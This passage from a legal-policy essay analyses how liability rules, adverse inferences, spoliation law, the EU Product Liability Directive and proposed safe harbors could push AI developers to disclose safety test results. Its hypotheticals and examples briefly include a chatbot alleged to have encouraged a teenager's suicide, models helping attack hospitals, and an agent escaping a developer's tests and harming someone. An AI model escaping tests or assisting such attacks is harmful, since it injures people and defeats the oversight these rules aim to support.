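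Shifting the burden of persuasion to the developer keeps some of negligence's advantage. If the developer expects to have probability q of convincing a jury that it was careful after adopting the advanced program, and no chance after adopting the basic one, the advanced program costs it 50 + 25 × (1 − q) million dollars. This is less than $60 million only if q is above 60%. The developer therefore has a reason to keep records that would convince a jury, but if juries are too hard to convince, the result is the same as under strict liability.

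### Easier cases and less digging

Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argued in 2022 that negligence has an advantage over strict liability because victims must investigate how the company managed its risks in order to prove fault. What they find can damage the company's reputation and alert regulators. If victims can win without this evidence, they have less reason to look for it. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds that found private lawsuits had helped start car recalls.

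Suppose a claim is worth $10 million, and an investigation costing $1 million would raise the victim's chance of winning from 10% to 60%. The investigation is worth $5 million, so the victim pays for it. If a malfunction doctrine had already raised the chance to 55%, the same investigation would be worth only $500,000, and the victim would not pay for it. But evidence of serious misconduct can also lead to punitive damages. If the investigation adds a 10% chance of $20 million in punitive damages, it is worth $2.5 million in total, and the victim pays for it.

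Ramakrishnan thinks the early AI lawsuits show that this incentive is strong. His main example is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025 by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. The family alleges that the chatbot encouraged him to kill himself. It also alleges that Sam Altman moved up the release of GPT-4o to beat Google by one day, cutting months of planned safety evaluation to a week, and that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Many other complaints against OpenAI make similar allegations.

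OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including with state-of-the-art tests on users' mental health, and that its published safety scorecard showed the model had passed. It also alleged that Raine had a pre-existing mental illness. These are claims rather than findings, and the two sides' claims about the testing don't directly contradict each other, since a model can pass tests that its developer rushed.

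The complaint shows that the family wanted to prove serious misconduct, but it is poor evidence that lawsuits reveal hidden facts. The family filed it before discovery, and *The Washington Post* had already reported in July 2024 that OpenAI compressed the model's safety tests into one week. The case also can't show how victims would behave if recovery became easier, because no malfunction doctrine was in place. A better test would compare what victims' lawyers request in discovery in states with and without such a doctrine.

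Ramakrishnan also replies to Jacob and Shapira that it may be morally wrong to make someone with a good claim bear extra cost and uncertainty so that the public can learn more. This is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting that the public might learn less.

### What the bills would change

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules and considers existing liability law sufficient, according to Stanciuc. Some members of Congress want to change that law.

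Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) in September 2025. It would create a federal right to sue over harm caused by AI systems but leave the burden of persuasion on the victim. The victim would have to prove that the developer more likely than not designed the system carelessly, failed to give adequate warnings, broke an express promise about the system, or sold or distributed it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The victim would also have to prove that this caused the harm.

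The bill would make some of this easier to prove. A court or jury could infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of a specific defect, if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and wasn't solely the result of other causes. Like Ramakrishnan's, this inference is permissive. A developer could also be liable for a defective system even if it had taken all possible care, but the victim would still have to prove the defect. For a defective design, this usually means showing that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, which is difficult without seeing the developer's research. The victim wouldn't have to show this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

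Another provision might encourage disclosure, although that isn't its obvious purpose. It would treat a system that didn't comply with an applicable safety statute as defective with respect to the risks the statute was meant to reduce. If SB 53 counted as such a statute, a developer that left a required risk assessment out of its transparency report might have its model treated as defective. The developer could reply that the duty to publish applies to the company, whereas the provision concerns a system that doesn't comply.

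Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft covers harm caused by AI agents and would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care (Stanciuc), so a third party such as a hospital would not need to prove carelessness. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would instead make developers liable only if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities, so the hospital would still need evidence about those limits.

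A New Jersey bill, A5607, would also make reasonable care irrelevant, but only for injuries to a chatbot's users. It would not help a hospital attacked by someone else's chatbot. The bill was still in committee in mid-November, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026).

The European Union has shifted burdens further than any of these American proposals would. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that the directive will make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. Courts must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. They must also presume a defect or causation if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical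 complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it wouldn't help the hospital either.

### Developers will choose favorable evidence

A developer that bears the burden of proof has a reason to produce evidence that helps it, but no reason to produce the rest. Suppose a dangerous model passes any one safety test half the time, and a safe model passes 90% of the time. If the developer ran three tests and the model passed all of them, the jury should be fairly reassured, because a dangerous model would do this only 12.5% of the time. But if the developer ran ten tests and showed the jury only three passes, the evidence would be almost worthless, because a dangerous model would pass at least three out of ten about 95% of the time.

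When a developer chooses which test results to emphasize, the jury can't correct for this unless it knows how many tests the developer ran. OpenAI's reliance on its published scorecard in *Raine* is an ordinary example of such a choice and doesn't imply that OpenAI hid anything. The victim's lawyers can request the other results in discovery, but they need to know what to ask for. This is another reason to make developers list all their tests.

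### When someone else misuses the model

If a criminal used the model to attack the hospital, the hospital must prove not only that the developer was careless but also that the attacker used this model and would have failed without it. In a negligence case, it must show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, contributed to the harm. If the developer should have run another test, for example, the hospital must prove that the test would have led the developer to delay the release or add a safeguard. Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many negligence claims, because outsiders can't trace what happens inside a model.

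Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole category of good claims. If a company fails to give a warning, many courts presume the victim would have followed one. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is careless because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. The court in *Haft* also relaxed the requirement. Judges tend to be more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, so Ramakrishnan speculates that they might dismiss more cases under strict liability, where victims wouldn't need to present such evidence.

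Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation under strict liability, since even the Future of Life Institute's bill applies only to harm "caused by" a frontier model. The malfunction doctrine may not help much with misuse either. If someone posing as a security researcher gets a model to find a software flaw, the model has done nothing that would be a crime for a human expert who was deceived in the same way.

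Sometimes the model causes some of the attacks, but nobody can tell which ones. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 attempted attacks succeed without the model and 15 succeed with it. The model is responsible for a third of the successful attacks, so each victim would probably have suffered the same attack without it. Under the usual standard of proof, every victim loses, even though the model caused five of the attacks. If 25 attacks succeeded with the model, it would be responsible for 60% of them, and every victim could win.

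Making the developer disprove causation wouldn't change either result if both sides had these figures. But if nobody had done the study, the victims would win by default, so a developer that expected only a small effect would have a reason to run it. A developer that expected a large effect would still avoid the study, because the result could expose it to punitive damages. That developer would lose the protection from liability that ignorance usually provides, but the public still wouldn't see the most alarming numbers.

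## Adverse inferences from missing or withheld evidence

A developer that has to prove it was careful can still leave its worst test results out of the evidence. Courts can respond by drawing an adverse inference, a conclusion that missing or withheld evidence would have hurt the party that should have produced it. In *Armory v. Delamirie*, a 1722 English case, a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and gave back the empty setting. The jury couldn't value stones it hadn't seen, so the judge told it to assume they were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

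### How much a missing result proves

Suppose 30% of a safety test's results are bad, and developers lose or withhold 80% of the bad results and 10% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 results, 240 of the 300 bad ones and 70 of the 700 good ones go missing. A missing result therefore has about a 77% chance (240 ÷ 310) of being bad.

| Share of all results that are bad | Bad results that go missing | Good results that go missing | Chance that a missing result was bad |
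| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| 30% | 80% | 1% | 97% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |

The inference works only if bad results go missing more often than good ones. If a careless company loses a fifth of its results, good and bad alike, a missing result is no more likely to be bad than any other. Once developers know that courts draw the inference, they should take more care to keep their good results, which makes the inference stronger. But if only 5% of results are bad, even a suspicious gap raises the chance that the missing result was bad to only 30%. A claimant would then need other evidence to show that the result was more likely bad than good.

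An accurate inference also doesn't stop a developer from destroying a bad result. Suppose a hospital sues for $100 million, and the jury would hold the developer liable 90% of the time after seeing a bad result and 20% of the time after seeing a good one. A developer that keeps a bad result expects to lose $90 million. If it deletes the result and the jury finds out, the jury is 77% sure that the result was bad, and holds the developer liable about 74% of the time. Deletion then saves the developer an expected $16 million, because the jury allows for the possibility that the missing result was good. If nobody notices the deletion, the jury relies on the ordinary 30% chance of a bad result, and the expected loss falls to $41 million.

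Courts can punish deletion more severely by making the developer lose the whole case. In this example, even that deters developers only if courts catch more than 83% of deletions. People who destroy records can also face up to 20 years in prison under federal obstruction laws. That risk may worry an employee more than any loss to the company, though prosecutors rarely bring such charges over private lawsuits.

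### Lost evidence in American courts

Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. The duty usually begins when the party reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, which can be well before anyone files one. In the late 1990s the chip designer Rambus planned a patent campaign against memory manufacturers and held "shred days" on which employees destroyed documents. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld a finding of spoliation because Rambus could foresee the litigation when it destroyed the documents.

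A frontier developer may test a model long before the model hurts anyone. If it deletes the raw results on a routine schedule and an attack on a hospital follows a year later, the developer may have had no duty to the hospital to keep them. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July, the duty to preserve evidence would begin almost at once. A breach of SB 53's duty to keep unredacted documents wouldn't necessarily count as spoliation. The committee that drafted the federal rule on lost electronic evidence explained that a duty to keep information for another purpose isn't automatically a duty to keep it for a lawsuit.

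Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), which took its present form in 2015, applies if a party should have preserved electronic information for litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace it. If a hospital sues an AI developer that lost its test results, and an outside evaluator has a copy, the hospital gets the copy and the court imposes no sanction under the rule. If the results are gone and the loss damages the hospital's case, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the damage, such as letting the hospital tell the jury about the loss. The judge can instruct the jury to presume that the results were unfavorable to the developer, or enter judgment against the developer, only after finding that the developer intended to deprive the hospital of the results.

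Before 2015, some federal courts gave the adverse-inference instruction when a party had lost evidence through negligence. The 2015 amendment to Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) ended this for electronic evidence and required intent, because information lost through carelessness may have favored either side. That reasoning is statistically sound, since a jury can't infer anything from a loss if the company loses good and bad files equally often. But intent is hard to prove. A developer that wants to get rid of bad results can set a short retention period for all its files, and it will look careless at worst.

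The penalty for failing to preserve evidence can depend heavily on the judge, as two antitrust cases against Google show. For years Google automatically deleted many employee chats after 24 hours and let employees decide which ones to save, even during lawsuits. In the case that Epic Games won in 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats from its opponents, and he told the jury it could infer that the deleted chats were unfavorable to Google. In the government's case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta criticized the same practice in 2024 but imposed no sanction, because a sanction wouldn't have changed his decision on liability.

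State courts have their own rules. In California, where the Raine family sued OpenAI, jurors may consider a party's willful suppression of evidence when deciding what to infer.

A judge can also order a party to keep evidence. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversation logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted them for a copyright case. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. Its duty to keep new logs ended that September. A hospital could ask for a similar order, but usually only after suing.

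Rule 37(e) covers only lost information. If the developer still has the results and defies an order to produce them, Rule 37(b) lets the judge treat the disputed facts as proved, bar a defense, or decide the case against the developer. The judge doesn't have to find an intent to deprive the hospital of evidence, although the harshest of these sanctions generally requires willfulness or bad faith. A developer that openly refuses to hand over a file may therefore face harsher sanctions than one that carelessly lost it.

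### Tests that nobody ran or recorded

None of these sanctions applies if the developer never ran the test. A party may have to preserve evidence, but it has no general duty to create evidence for a future opponent. Skipped tests also weaken the inference from a missing result, because a jury can't tell whether the developer hid the result or never had one. Suppose developers skip half of all tests without knowing how they would have turned out, and treat the results of the rest as before. The chance that a model with no disclosed result failed, or would have failed, then falls from 77% to 41%.

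Developers probably don't skip tests at random. If they suspected trouble and skipped 80% of the tests that would have gone badly but only 20% of the others, there would be a 60% chance that a skipped test would have gone badly. A jury could then reasonably hold the missing results against the developer, but spoliation law still wouldn't support an instruction to do so. The hospital would have to argue that skipping the test was itself negligent. *Haft* wouldn't help much, because the motel there had broken a safety statute.

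An organization that avoids learning about dangers may have no incriminating file to destroy. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident, which found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted even though companies complied with formal procedures.

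Other findings exist but never reach a jury. Engineers may discuss an alarming result in a meeting without writing it down. A company may have its lawyers commission an investigation so that it can claim legal privilege over the report, and courts generally don't let juries infer anything from such a claim. But a court can reject the claim. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019, a court made the bank hand over a consultant's report that its lawyers had commissioned, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. A developer would have even more trouble claiming privilege over routine evaluation results.

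### Evidence that only the other side sees

If the threat of an adverse inference makes a developer produce its results, they go to the hospital's lawyers, not to the public. Parties in American lawsuits exchange most evidence without filing it in court. A judge who finds good cause can issue a protective order that limits who may see trade secrets and confidential research, and in complex cases the two sides often draft the order together. The developer then marks its own documents as confidential, and the hospital's lawyers can't show them to a reporter or sometimes even to the hospital's own engineers. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such an order didn't violate the First Amendment.

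Trials are public, and judges usually demand stronger reasons for sealing evidence used at trial. But only about 1% of federal civil cases reach trial. Many settle, and the settlement may require the claimant to keep quiet and return or destroy the documents. A 2019 Reuters investigation found that judges had allowed evidence on public health and safety to be kept secret in about half of 115 large product-defect cases.

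One family's lawsuit against General Motors uncovered evidence that the company had quietly redesigned a faulty ignition switch without changing its part number. The family settled confidentially in September 2013, and General Motors began recalling the affected cars five months later. The company's compensation fund eventually attributed 124 deaths to the switch. The lawsuit probably helped bring about the recall, so discovery can be useful even when the public doesn't see the evidence. However, drivers had to wait for the company to act.

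Florida restricts court orders and settlements that conceal a public hazard. Texas presumes that certain discovery documents about public safety are open to the public, even if nobody has filed them in court. A legislature could write a similar rule for AI, but publishing everything would be a mistake, because the transcript of a cyber evaluation may contain a working attack. Protective orders also give a developer less reason to fight a request for documents. A better rule might let claimants' lawyers send safety evidence to a regulator even when a protective order or settlement would otherwise forbid it.

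### The European Union's presumption of defect

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes withholding evidence riskier in European courts. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, although a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

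Suppose an attacker uses a commercial AI model to shut down a hospital's systems, and a patient is injured because surgeons have to postpone her operation. The directive doesn't help the hospital, but the patient could sue the developer. She would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps logs from the attacker's computer and published reports that the model can carry out such attacks. If she asked, the court would then have to order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it had, as far as necessary and proportionate.

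The developer couldn't refuse just because its results were trade secrets. The court must consider the developer's interest in confidentiality, and can restrict how people use the information during and after the case. It can also make the developer present technical evidence in an understandable form. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a review by the law firm Reed Smith, says companies may have to compile and classify evidence for this purpose. It also warns that many member states don't recognize privilege for communications with in-house lawyers. Mondaq's *New Product Liability Directive* explains that the disclosure duty is a large change for Germany, where civil procedure generally had none on this scale.

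If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the model was defective. The patient doesn't have to prove that the developer meant to hide anything, which makes this presumption much easier to obtain than an adverse-inference instruction under Rule 37(e). She still has to prove her injury and that the defect caused it, but once a defect is established, the court presumes causation if the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the developer owes her.

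Sometimes the patient won't be able to explain what went wrong even after the developer discloses everything it has. Under the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove, she then has to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. This helps most in countries with a demanding standard of proof, such as Germany, where a judge ordinarily has to be convinced of a fact. Showing that the fact is likely should be considerably easier.

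The developer might rebut these presumptions by showing that the model's safeguards provided the safety people are entitled to expect, or that the attacker would have succeeded without the model. It has a separate defense if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge wasn't advanced enough to reveal the defect at release or while the developer controlled the model.

This defense depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a developer gains nothing by skipping a test that others knew how to run. This is an advantage over rules that hold a company liable only for dangers it knew about. The advantage is smaller for the newest models, because the developer may be the only organization able to invent the test that would reveal the danger.

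### When a developer would rather accept the presumption

The presumption can make the developer lose the patient's case, but disclosing the evidence may cost it much more. Suppose she claims €200,000, and the evidence would also help 500 other people bring similar claims, each with a 20% chance of success. Withholding it can cost the developer little more than €200,000, while disclosing it could add €20 million in expected damages. Confidentiality measures would reduce that €20 million. The directive sets no fine for refusing to disclose, so only national procedural law can add further pressure.

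The duty also covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". It doesn't clearly cover results that the developer deleted before the dispute, and it doesn't cover results that never existed. Another presumption might partly help in these cases. Courts must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the harm she suffered. No court has yet decided whether Article 55 of the AI Act counts as such a requirement, but if it does, a developer that skipped a required evaluation might face a presumption of defect.

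Under the directive, individuals, or others suing on their behalf, can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that the owner doesn't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of nonprofessional data. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money lost through an AI agent's mistake (ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026)). It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that releases a model's weights for free as part of its business might still be liable, because the directive's definition of marketing a product includes supplying it without charge.

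A developer isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service. That defense alone would probably have defeated a claim over the Hugging Face attack.

### Which member states have transposed the directive

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by December 9, 2026. Reed Smith found in late summer that only three had finished adopting theirs.

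| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
| --- | --- |
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken, no draft published | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

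Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which applies from December 9 and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). At least four countries are therefore ready, but Austria's government, which consulted on a draft until November 12, still hadn't put a bill before parliament on December 4 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

A patient in a country that misses the deadline can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe her compensation for its delay. Meanwhile, developers will face different disclosure rules depending on where a victim can sue.

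The finished laws will also differ, although the directive generally forbids member states from setting stricter or more lenient rules than its own. Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier to obtain the presumption for complex cases. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this test. Some countries are writing new disclosure rules, while others rely partly or wholly on their existing procedures. The directive does let countries depart from the defense for undiscoverable defects, and Finland will continue to exclude it.

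### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. According to a draft text from the Council of the EU, the directive would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over damage caused by AI. It would therefore have helped people suing under national negligence law, whether or not they could also claim for a defective product.

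If a company refused a person's request for evidence about a high-risk AI system, the Commission's proposal would have let that person ask a court, before suing for damages, to order the company to disclose or preserve the evidence. If the company disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care in the way the evidence was meant to prove. In some cases the court would also have presumed that this breach influenced what the AI system did. The company could have rebutted both presumptions.

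Both individuals and businesses could have used these rules, and the proposal covered any type of damage that national law recognized. Orders to preserve evidence would also have made it harder for a company to delete its results once a victim had complained. But the disclosure rules applied only to high-risk systems, a category that the AI Act defines mainly by use, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model that helped someone attack a hospital probably wouldn't have qualified.

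The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the withdrawal was also part of the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the center-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That is a weak answer for victims, because the Act regulates developers but doesn't give the people they harm a general right to compensation.

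Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new law to cover testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed debate to recent incidents with AI agents, including harm during testing. Such a law could apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### A presumption for copyrighted training data

The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would apply a similar presumption to a narrower question. It would help copyright owners find out whether a developer had trained a generative AI model on their work. Senator Peter Welch introduced a version in November 2024, and Representatives Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced another in January 2026, according to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*.

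An owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used a work could ask the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena. The developer would have to promptly provide copies or records of the training material, and the owner would have to keep them confidential. If the developer didn't comply, courts would presume that it had used the work unless it proved otherwise. Courts could penalize owners who requested subpoenas in bad faith.

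The copyright owner could therefore obtain evidence before writing a complaint, which is when a hospital suing over an AI attack would also need it most. But the presumption would establish only that the developer had used the work, and the developer could still argue that copyright law allowed the use.

A similar law could let a hospital request conversation logs showing whether an attacker had used a particular model. If the developer ignored the request, the court would presume that the attacker had used it. This might work fairly well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. But if the developer had kept no logs, a court would have to decide whether an empty reply counted as compliance.

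The method is harder to adapt to evaluation results. Whether a book was in the training data is a yes-or-no question, while an evaluation may show which attacks a model can carry out, how often it succeeds and which safeguards fail. If a developer withheld the results, a court could presume that its model was dangerous. But a developer with alarming results might accept that presumption, and the people defending hospitals still wouldn't learn which attacks to prepare for.

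## Reduced liability in exchange for disclosure

A legislature can encourage disclosure by reducing liability for developers that disclose, while leaving it unchanged for those that stay silent. Lawyers call this protection a safe harbor.

### When relief works like a penalty

Suppose a developer finds that its model can attack hospital networks, and there is a 1% chance of an attack that causes $1 billion in losses. If the developer keeps the result secret, the victims have a 20% chance of winning in court, so it expects to pay $2 million. If it publishes the result, their chance rises to 70% and it expects to pay $7 million. Preparing the publication costs another $1 million.

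With no special rule, silence is $6 million cheaper than disclosure. A $3.5 billion penalty for hiding the result, payable whenever the victims win, would add $7 million to the expected cost of silence. Immunity for developers that publish would instead cut the cost of disclosure by $7 million. Either rule would make disclosure $1 million cheaper than silence.

The rules affect victims and safety differently. Suppose a $3 million filter would halve the chance of an attack, and that this reduction is worth $5 million to society. The last two columns assume that the developer chooses silence or disclosure, whichever costs it less.

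| Rule | Cost of silence | Cost of disclosure | Victims' expected compensation | What the filter saves the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No special rule | $2 million | $8 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| $3.5 billion penalty for silence | $9 million | $8 million | $7 million | $3.5 million |
| Full immunity after disclosure | $2 million | $1 million | $0 | $0 |
| Victims can't use the disclosed report in court | $2 million | $3 million | $2 million | $1 million |
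| The same, plus fines for silence that average $2 million | $4 million | $3 million | $2 million | $1 million |

Only the penalty leads the developer to install the filter. Partial immunity can't get the developer to both disclose and install the filter, because it won't disclose unless the law cuts its damages by more than 86%, and it won't install the filter if the law cuts them by more than 14%. The legislature could make the filter a condition of immunity, but it would have to know in advance which precautions matter.

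Victims might still gain from full immunity if the disclosure helps them protect themselves. If hospitals could use the published result to halve the risk, they would avoid $5 million in expected losses and give up only $2 million in expected compensation.

A safe harbor is worth no more to a developer than the liability it removes. If victims won only 5% of their suits against a developer that stayed silent, its expected liability would be $500,000, and even full immunity wouldn't persuade it to spend $1 million on disclosure. Shifting the burden of proof and allowing adverse inferences increase the expected liability for staying silent, which makes a safe harbor more attractive.

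Developers choose whether to join, and those with the most dangerous models gain the most from joining. If a model were ten times less likely to cause the attack, its developer would expect to pay only $200,000 if it stayed silent, so it wouldn't join. This self-selection is useful if the developers that join report honestly. If nobody checks the reports, developers can get immunity with reports as vague as most Proposition 65 warnings.

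Reducing liability can also restore the incentive to test. In the earlier example of a $2 million test, a duty to disclose stopped the developer from testing because bad news would cost it $30 million in lost sales and lawsuits. If $22 million of that came from lawsuits and the law barred them, bad news would cost $8 million. The expected gain from testing, in millions of dollars, would then be 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 8 − 2 = 0.4, so the developer would run the test.

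### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act on June 12, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses the product to serve a client. If a doctor relied on a model that recommended a dangerous dose, the injured patient could sue the doctor but not the developer.

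To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both current. The model card would describe the training data, evaluation methods, performance, limitations and safeguards, at least as rigorously as the developer's industry peers. The model specification would contain the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including hidden prompts and the guidance given to human raters. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about the product's known limitations and failures.

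The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A developer would also lose it if it failed to update its documents within 30 days of discovering a serious new way the product can fail, and this omission caused harm after the deadline. This is the bill's best provision for disclosure, because it exposes developers to liability for staying silent about a newly discovered danger. But the 30 days start only when the developer discovers the problem, so a developer that chooses not to look keeps its immunity. The standard for model cards is also weak, since it falls if the whole industry publishes less.

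Lummis said that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025), which is fair. For example, the bill wouldn't affect liability for self-driving vehicles (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Shield AI Developers From Civil Liability*, 2025). It also wouldn't protect a developer whose model a criminal used against a hospital, because the criminal isn't a professional serving a client. The bill therefore gives developers little reason to disclose the capabilities that matter most here.

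FYI's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), a tracker from the American Institute of Physics, lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction.

### Private certification

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, proposed a broader safe harbor in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private organizations to write safety standards and certify developers. Developers that chose to join would undergo an audit about once a year, and in return nobody could sue them in tort over a customer's misuse of their models.

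The protection wouldn't apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the certifier could revoke it if the developer broke the standards. It also wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models. If a customer used a certified developer's model to encrypt a hospital's records, the hospital couldn't sue the developer. But if an agent escaped from the developer's tests and harmed someone, that person could still sue.

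Ball is skeptical of applying tort liability to general-purpose technologies and compares AI developers to telephone companies, which don't pay when someone uses a phone to commit fraud. The comparison is weaker for a model that plans and carries out an attack itself. Unlike a telephone company, an AI developer can also test in advance whether its product will give a novice expert help.

The certifier could examine internal test results that a court would see only after an injury, if at all. However, developers would choose their certifiers and presumably pay them, so a certifier could attract customers by being lenient. Ball answers that the government could revoke a negligent certifier's license, and every developer covered by that certifier would then lose protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but only if they expect the government to act before a disaster.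 The proposal also doesn't specifically require certifiers to publish what they find, so the public might learn only that a developer had passed.

Ball suggests that legislatures could limit the safe harbor to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. Above that level, the developer could lose its protection entirely or receive only a rebuttable presumption that it had taken reasonable care. No legislature has adopted the full exchange, although Connecticut's General Assembly passed a bill in 2026 to create a voluntary pilot program for private organizations that assess AI systems, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

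### The Illinois shield

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill numbered SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability only for the largest disasters. It defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer could therefore have been liable for an autonomous attack that caused $900 million in property damage but immune if the damage reached $1.1 billion.

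To qualify for the shield, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report summarizing its test results. The shield didn't depend on continued compliance after release. The developer would have lost it only by causing the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could have skipped the documents for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee that the model's capabilities or risks would differ materially from those of one it had already evaluated.

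Nobody would have checked the published documents, and the developer could have redacted "proprietary information" without explaining why. A developer with a similar protocol could instead have qualified by letting a federal agency evaluate its models and release information about those already on the market, which might have produced better evidence. It could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the EU's requirements.

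OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it, as Munis reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law usually ignores the state of mind of a company engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who favors strict liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". The criticism seems right for disclosure as well as compensation, because California already required large developers to publish similar documents, so the shield would have given them a great deal of protection for very little new information.

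In May 2026 OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbor and had only been silent about it. Transformer reports that the bill's sponsor had earlier described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill never left committee, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois instead passed its audit law, which both companies supported and which offers no reduced liability in exchange for disclosure.

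### Protecting the report instead of the developer

Congress has considered a narrower kind of relief. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of certain models to report dangerous behavior and capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days. A developer would have to report, for instance, evidence that its model could help people make biological weapons they couldn't otherwise make, even if nobody had tried to use it that way. It would also have to report incidents that it avoided only by luck. The fine for not reporting could reach $2 million a day.

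In return, nobody could use the report, or any material created solely to prepare it, in a lawsuit or prosecution against the developer that filed the report. But a hospital could still sue using evidence it obtained independently, including the original test results. Victims would therefore keep roughly the evidence they would have had without the report, as in the last row of the table above.

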